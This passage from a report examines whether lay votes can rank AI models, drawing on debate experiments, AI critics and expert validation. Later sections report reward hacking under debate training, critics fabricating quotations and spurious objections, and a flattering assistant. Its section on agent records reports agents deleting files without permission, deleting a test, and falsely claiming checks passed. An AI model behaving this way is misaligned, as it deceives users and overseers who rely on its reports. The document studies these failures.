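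But the single adviser was a weak baseline in both studies, because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real chatbot usually tries to give the right answer and often succeeds. The trials therefore show that debate protects judges from a dishonest adviser better than questioning that adviser does, but not that debate is better than taking advice from a good model.

### The trial with 507 people

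Debaters arguing about the stories had a text that settled the question and that only they could read. Models in an Arena battle have no such text, and neither did the debaters in Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study. The researchers wrote pairs of opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended the statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The 507 participants, who were not experts in these subjects, chose a statement and gave their confidence. Most then read a debate and chose again, while one group questioned a single adviser instead.

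| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by the judges' confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges' accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount after debate, but did not improve with a single adviser. With 92 people, the 95% interval for individual judges' final accuracy after debate is about 48% to 68%, so they may have done no better than a coin toss. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started ten points below the single-adviser group. The final nine-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

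The results for voting are stronger. For weighted voting, the interval runs from about 54% to 76%, which is above chance. Consistent with Condorcet's theorem, pooling opinions did not help before the debate, when most individual judges were wrong, but it did help once the debate had moved most of them to the right side. Giving more weight to confident judges also made sense, because those at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

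Weaker AI judges gained little from debate. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. A small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not help significantly. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, while the participants knew much less and could learn more from a debate.

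### When a critic has something to add

Elasky and colleagues studied AI judges who could see everything the debaters saw. Their critic could agree with an answer instead of having to attack it. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. Both conditions held in three of the five pairings, where the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with a single adviser and rejected right answers about as often.

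In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judges also checked much less themselves once a critic had given its opinion. They summarised its objection as evidence instead of testing it against the problem. Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, a leaderboard could get most of the benefit from one short critique.

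### What happens when debaters train to win

None of the models in these trials had been trained to debate. Training might make them more honest, as Irving and colleagues hoped, or just better at manipulating the judge. Two studies from 2026 provide conflicting evidence.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They first rewarded the model only for convincing the judge. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. By the time training was 60% complete, almost every solution contained text that imitated the judge or an opponent.

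The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Rewarding the model for correct answers instead raised accuracy to 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training to convince the judge and training on an answer key. Debate's stability matters more than the extra two points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

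Debate had this benefit only when the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length impressed the judge. Even with a limit, when the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the other side of misreading the problem. Letting the other side reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

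The second study, by Wells and colleagues, also trained a model and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The model solved more problems, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies' results partly to the problems used. Wells's model could already solve nearly all of its problems and judge the solutions, so it had little to gain from learning more mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models and training methods.

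In one of the attempts they abandoned, which resembles an Arena battle, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions side by side and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge responded to things other than correctness. Seeing two answers may therefore protect voters less than one would hope. However, both solutions came from the same model, and disagreements between models from different companies may be more useful.

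### Why the results differ

Debate improved accuracy most when debaters had decisive evidence that the judge lacked and the judge could trust the quotations. Someone who has not read a story learns a great deal from a genuine passage. In the DeepMind study, workers could search the web themselves, so two opposing write-ups gave them little they could not find on their own. Carro's debaters knew things the participants did not, but could not prove that a claim was genuine, and individual judges did only slightly better than chance.

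A critic that knows the right answer may still fail to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic, it quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the right verdict.

Training debaters to win makes the judge's weaknesses matter more. An untrained debater may never learn that a judge favours long objections, but a trained one will, because it is rewarded each time a long objection sways the judge. Debate then helps only if exposing real mistakes remains an easier way to win than exploiting the judge.

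### One assisted vote

In the earlier example about the deposit, model B correctly tells the tenant that the deadline to sue has passed, but she votes for model A, whose friendly answer is that she has six years.

Suppose the site records this vote and then shows her a short critique of each answer. The critique of A's answer says A applied the general deadline for written contracts, but a separate housing law sets three years for deposits. It quotes the relevant sentence of that law and links to it. The critique of B's answer says B overlooked an extension for tenants who complained in writing. The critic invented this extension, so the critique cites no source.

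The tenant opens the link and finds the quoted sentence. She searches the same law for the extension and doesn't find it, so she changes her vote to B. The site stores the second vote next to the first. She didn't need to know housing law to do this. She couldn't tell which deadline was right, but the critiques let her check something easier, whether a certain sentence exists and covers her lease.

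The second part of that question may still be too hard for her. If the law applies only to some kinds of lease, a genuine quotation could mislead her. Letting Model A raise this point in a reply would turn the critique into a short debate, but then she would have to judge the reply as well.

Whether votes informed by AI critiques improve the ranking depends on how voters treat bad critiques. If voters always believe the critic, the leaderboard will reflect the critic's judgments. As in the sandwiching trials, checking the critiques helps only if voters reject more bad ones than good ones, which becomes harder as the critic improves.

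Voters would also find it hard to learn how far to trust the critic. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants. After a vote, Arena reveals which models wrote the answers but not which answer was right, so its voters would be like the participants without feedback.

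### What assistance would cost

Critiques take time to read and even more time to check. Workers in the DeepMind study took about four minutes per sentence, and McAleese and colleagues' reviewers took 50 minutes per program. Adding four minutes to each of the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's text ranking would require more than 600,000 hours of unpaid work. Many visitors would skip the critiques, and those who read them might not be typical visitors.

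A critic may also share the mistakes of the models it reviews. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincided on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete overlap). They found 0.60 between a Claude and a Gemini model, but only about 0.41 between a model and a group of people. A second AI is therefore more likely than people to miss the first one's mistakes. If both answers in a battle give an outdated deadline and the critic confirms it, the voter will get three matching opinions and feel surer.

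Favouritism would be harder to notice. Elasky and colleagues cite 2023 research that found AI judges tend to favour their own output, and a critic might similarly favour models from its own family. Even a slight preference would matter. Suppose two models are equally good, but the critic favours the one from its own family in 55% of their battles. If voters follow the critic 60% of the time and otherwise split evenly, that model wins 53% of the votes and leads by 21 rating points. In late November 2026, only 26 points separated the first and tenth models on Arena's text leaderboard.

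A critic's bias would affect every vote in the same way, unlike the scattered mistakes of individual voters. McAleese and colleagues similarly warned that when a critic helps produce training data, it may remove some human biases but add new and more consistent ones, which could make the trained model worse. Developers could also train their models to write answers that the critic is less likely to criticize.

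Finally, a vote cast with AI help doesn't record what the voter would have preferred without it. When people in the summary study saw critiques, their average rating of the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, although the summaries were of the same kind. This change helps the tenant, who wanted the right deadline. But someone who liked a joke gains nothing from reading that its premise is implausible, and a vote changed for that reason is weaker evidence of what the person enjoys.

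Storing the first vote keeps the two kinds of information separate. Asking for it before showing the critique may also improve the second vote, since research cited by Jain and colleagues found that people rely less blindly on AI advice if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. The site would then have two rankings, and where they differed, its operators could not tell from the votes alone whether the critic had informed or misled the voters.

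## How can one test whether voters can still rank the models, and what could support their votes?

The operator of a leaderboard can test its voters by having experts judge a sample of battles and comparing their verdicts with the votes. A few hundred battles are enough to reveal a serious problem, and a company of Arena's size could easily afford that. Expert verdicts on every battle would cost too much, so the company also needs to know which votes to trust and what to use in place of the others.

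### Choosing and judging the battles

The test should concentrate on the current top models, where voters are most likely to fail, and sample each subject and level of difficulty separately. If expert prompts make up 5.5% of the total, a random sample of 400 battles would contain only about 22 of them. Drawing 100 battles each from easy and hard prompts in law and in programming would show much better where voters go wrong. Law is included because, in Arena's automatic fact-checks, answers on legal and government tasks were the least accurate of any field. The site would then weight each group by its share of all prompts to draw conclusions about the overall ranking.

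Arena already fact-checks randomly chosen battles, including about 130,000 from text chats by July 2026, and could have people judge some of them too. Two experts in the subject would judge each battle without seeing the models' names, the original vote or each other's verdict. They would have about 20 minutes to look things up. A housing lawyer given the tenant's question could use that time to find the law that sets the deadline and check whether it covers the lease.

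The experts should say which answer is more accurate and, separately, which they would rather have received. Otherwise there would be no way to distinguish a voter's mistake from a difference in taste. Voters could also add a line about what they needed the answer for, since later judges often lack that context.

Two groups of lay people would judge the same battles. One would get plenty of time and a bonus for accuracy, to show how many of the original mistakes came from haste. The other would see AI critiques before choosing.

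### How many verdicts the test needs

If voters agree with an expert in 72% of 400 battles, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 400) = 0.044

or about 4 percentage points. In a group of 100 battles it is about 9 points, which is still enough to distinguish a subject with 72% agreement from one with 55%.

Finding out whether voters and experts rank two models differently takes many battles between the same two models. Suppose experts prefer model A in 60% of battles, while lay voters split evenly. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must supply

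(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385 votes

This formula assumes that the groups judge different battles. If they judge the same battles and disagree in 28% of them, about 212 battles are enough. If experts prefer A in only 55% of battles, separate groups need about 1,560 votes each. The top ten models form 45 pairs, so spreading 400 battles over them would leave about nine per pair. It is better to choose one or two pairs whose order matters.

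Two experts spending 20 minutes each on 400 battles would work about 267 hours. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers $17.50 for a task of about that length. At that rate, the 800 verdicts would cost $14,000. Specialists charge more, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with Arena's annualized sales of $100 million. Getting one verdict on each of the 9.2 million votes behind the text ranking would cost $161 million at the freelancers' rate.

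### Planted questions and unchanged models

Experts make mistakes too, so the test should include some questions with known answers. The site could show visitors a tax calculation or a programming task and ask them to choose between a right and a wrong answer, both given by current models. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be easier or harder to spot. If voters are right about three-quarters of the time, 300 choices per subject would measure their accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

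Planted questions can also measure how much presentation sways voters. Half the voters would see the right answer in a longer, better formatted version, and the other half would see the wrong answer presented that way. Suppose voters choose correctly 85% of the time when the right answer looks better and 55% of the time when it looks worse. Looking only at their average accuracy of 70%, one would miss that presentation changes it by 30 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

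Researchers already test AI judges with benchmarks. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges need to become stronger as models' answers become more sophisticated, and that most existing tests measure whether judges agree with human preferences. Planted questions would instead test whether human voters are right.

Visitors may care less about the answers to test questions, since they did not ask them. Putting a wrong answer into a visitor's own conversation would be more realistic, but someone who asked about ibuprofen, for example, might act on it. The site should therefore tell visitors that the questions are a test.

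Models that stay fixed can help separate changes in the voters from changes in the answers. Chen and colleagues used such models to show that voters' standards had risen, and also found a way to correct for this. The share of "both are bad" votes in a model's battles grew by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, but only 0.19 points of that growth remained after they adjusted for the trend in battles between other fixed models.

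A leaderboard should keep two recent models, unchanged, in its battles and have experts judge that pair too. A pair from 2023 would show only that voters can still tell two weak models apart. If voters later agree with experts less often on new models than on the unchanged pair in the same month, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because it should lower agreement on both.

### What would count as failure

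The site's operators should publish their criteria before they see the results. In the table, a clear preference means that the 95% interval for a model's win rate is entirely above or entirely below 50%.

| Result for models A and B | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Experts clearly prefer A, voters clearly prefer B | The votes put the models in the wrong order |
| Experts clearly prefer A, a large number of votes split evenly | Voters miss a real difference |
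| Both clearly prefer A, but voters by a smaller margin | The order is right, but the scores understate the gap |
| Experts split evenly and often disagree with each other | No evidence that voters are wrong |

Either of the first two results could reasonably count as a failure for that pair if the experts based their preference on accuracy. A smaller margin is a failure only if readers use the scores to judge how far apart the models are.

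Voters' agreement with experts on individual battles should be judged separately, against chance and against how often experts agree with one another. If experts prefer model A in 60% of battles and voters split evenly between A and B, the two groups would agree half the time by chance. If voters agree with experts in 52% of battles, while experts agree with one another in 85%, the votes add almost no information about which answer is better. If voters fail this test only on legal prompts, that would be a reason to stop counting lay votes on those prompts, but votes on recipes and web pages could still count.

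The site also should not count an inconclusive result as a pass. If the estimated gap between experts and voters is 4 points, with an interval from −3 to 11, the sample is too small to show whether there is a gap.

The site should report the results of assisted votes separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong. Voters who simply follow a good critic will also agree with experts more often, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that they are judging the answers better themselves.

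### How far expert labels can stretch

If the test finds a bias, the site could try to correct its millions of votes with a few hundred expert verdicts, using prediction-powered inference, a method that Arena's chief executive Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Suppose model A wins 50% of 100,000 votes. In 400 of those battles, A wins 51% according to the voters and 60% according to experts. The votes seem to understate A's win rate by 9 points, and adding these to the original 50% gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

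Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels such a correction can save. The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the cheap verdicts and the expert ones. However many cheap verdicts the site collects, they can multiply the value of its expert labels by at most

1 / (1 - ρ²)

If experts prefer A in 60% of battles, voters split evenly, and the two groups agree 72% of the time, then ρ is about 0.45 and the limit is 1.25. The 400 expert labels combined with all the votes then give about as precise an estimate as 500 expert labels alone.

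The paper's main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge's verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. When a model is nearly always right, most of the information lies in its rare mistakes, and a judge who errs at least as often as the model makes those mistakes hard to pick out.

The proof assumes that each item has one of two outcomes, that the expert labels are correct and come from a random sample, and that the correction is itself unbiased. It also treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which prompts are hard for the judge. Comparing the judge with the model makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If checking is much easier, as with the bill-splitting page, the judge can be more accurate than the model, which can further reduce the number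 of expert labels needed. A judge who makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce that number to a quarter.

Dorner and colleagues state that their results also apply to human crowd workers, but the factor of two does not automatically apply to Arena. A model's score on a leaderboard is its win rate against other models, not the share of questions it answers correctly. Between two close competitors, that rate might be 55%. Voters who agree with experts 72% of the time exceed it, so the factor of two no longer follows, although the general limit, 1 / (1 - ρ²), still holds. For votes to double the value of expert labels in an even match, voters would have to agree with experts in about 85% of battles, which is more than in any of the comparisons described earlier.

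The savings were also modest in practice. When GPT-4 stood in for experts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the limit on savings came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Dividing the prompts into groups first rarely helped by more than a factor of two.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and lets those rates vary between kinds of answer. The site would still need expert labels to learn those rates for lay voters.

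Dorner and colleagues also show why a high agreement rate does not guarantee the right order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, model A answers 90% correctly and model B 95%, and both models are right whenever the judge is. If the models are marked against the judge's answers, A scores 90%, because it matches the judge on the 80% the judge gets right and on another 10% that both get wrong. B is the better model but scores 85%, because it and the judge are both wrong on only 5%. The test should therefore report which model benefits from the disagreements as well as how many there are.

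Replacing the experts with an AI judge would bring back the same problem. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

### Expert categories and paid experts

A separate ranking for expert prompts takes little extra work, because it uses votes the site already has, and Arena's version has separated some models that look equal on the general leaderboard. But it does not test voters' knowledge, and it relies on fewer votes. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes in late November. If 5.5% of those were on expert prompts, its expert rating would rest on about 230 votes. That gives a margin of error of roughly 45 rating points, more than the 26 points between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard. Planted questions could improve such a ranking by identifying voters who know the subject.

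Paid experts have the better record, as the translation studies showed. But Dorner and colleagues say that expert labelling is slow and costly, and that even experts find new models increasingly hard to evaluate. If the experts also write the prompts, the ranking will reflect what they or their employer consider important. Having the experts judge a sample of users' battles avoids this problem.

### Rankings for a particular prompt

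A site can use votes on similar prompts to estimate which model would do best on a particular prompt, rather than averaging over everything users ask. Max, Arena's service that picks a model for each prompt, relies on more than 5 million votes. Arena says AutoEval, which predicts votes with a reward model, can rank models for a chosen field in under an hour.

Such rankings can help because models' strengths differ between subjects, as the votes on data processing showed. Someone who needs help with a spreadsheet learns little from a score that mostly reflects other tasks.

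Narrower rankings do not make voters better informed, however. If most tenants vote for the answer with the wrong deadline, a ranking for tenancy questions will favour the model that gave it, and a service trained on those votes could send the next tenant to the same model. The general ranking at least dilutes such mistakes with votes on easier questions. Prompt-specific rankings are most useful in fields where the expert test has shown that voters can judge the answers.

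### Records of what agents did

When an AI agent carries out a task, the site can record its actions as well as the user's opinion. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session on Agent Arena, its leaderboard for agents, and compares each model's outcomes with those of an average model. If a model completed 62% of its tasks and the average was 50%, its "net improvement" on that measure would be 12 points. Without random assignment, users might give the hardest jobs to the strongest models, making those models look worse than they are.

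Two of the original measures came from the record: how many further commands an agent needed to recover after one failed, and whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist. Neither depends on the user's knowledge, but a program can run without an error message and still miscalculate the interest on a tenant's deposit.

The other three measures depended on users, who can check only part of the work. In one week, agents wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session, and few users are likely to have read every line before approving the code.

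Arena revised the method in November 2026. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on 1.06 million sessions with 69 models, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by only 4 points and trailed Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 8, so the three models are nearly equal for a reader who cares mainly about finished work. Most of Fable 5.2's overall lead must come from the other measures, which cover praise and complaints, response to corrections, and reliable use of commands.

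The Arena Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, measures agent behavior that users may not notice. Its three measures are unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. The index compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better. Even so, Arena found agents that had deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have performed checks.

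A user may approve an agent's work after reading "all tests passed", but checking the record can reveal that the agent never ran them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it could not convert. Agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of sessions. Zhang warns against using the results to compare models, because each model had a different, non-random set of sessions.

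If Arena's 90,000 sessions were spread evenly across the models, each would have about 3,300, enough to distinguish a 2% rate of deception from a 3% one. But these measures cover honesty and obedience, not the quality of the work, and an honest agent can still do poor work. Nobody can read 90,000 long sessions, so experts should check a sample of the classifications, including sessions where no problem was found. The method also helps the tenant little, because the record of a short chat contains only her question and the answers.

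### When experts disagree or fall behind

The experts used as the standard also disagree, so the test can measure voters against the rate at which experts agree with one another, and a third expert can settle disputes. If each expert is right 87% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 95% of the time. Experts who learned from the same textbooks will share some mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller. When the experts still disagree after comparing their reasons, the site should record that the question has no settled answer.

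The more serious objection is that models will surpass the experts too. Experts would then also be weak judges, and Dorner and colleagues' limit would apply to their votes as it does to the crowd's.

Experts need only recognise the better answer, not produce it, and they can have time, references and perhaps an AI critique to help them. Planting questions with known answers can show whether they still recognise it. If specialists choose the right answer to planted legal questions 90% of the time, their verdicts on similar battles are still useful, but at 55% the site should stop treating those verdicts as the standard.

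Some answers can also be checked without an expert's opinion. A program can be run against tests its author has not seen, a proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a court may eventually rule on whether the tenant sued in time. These checks are slower or cover only certain tasks, but they do not become less reliable as models improve. Where no such check exists and experts can no longer recognise the better answer, a leaderboard can show what people prefer but not whether they are right.
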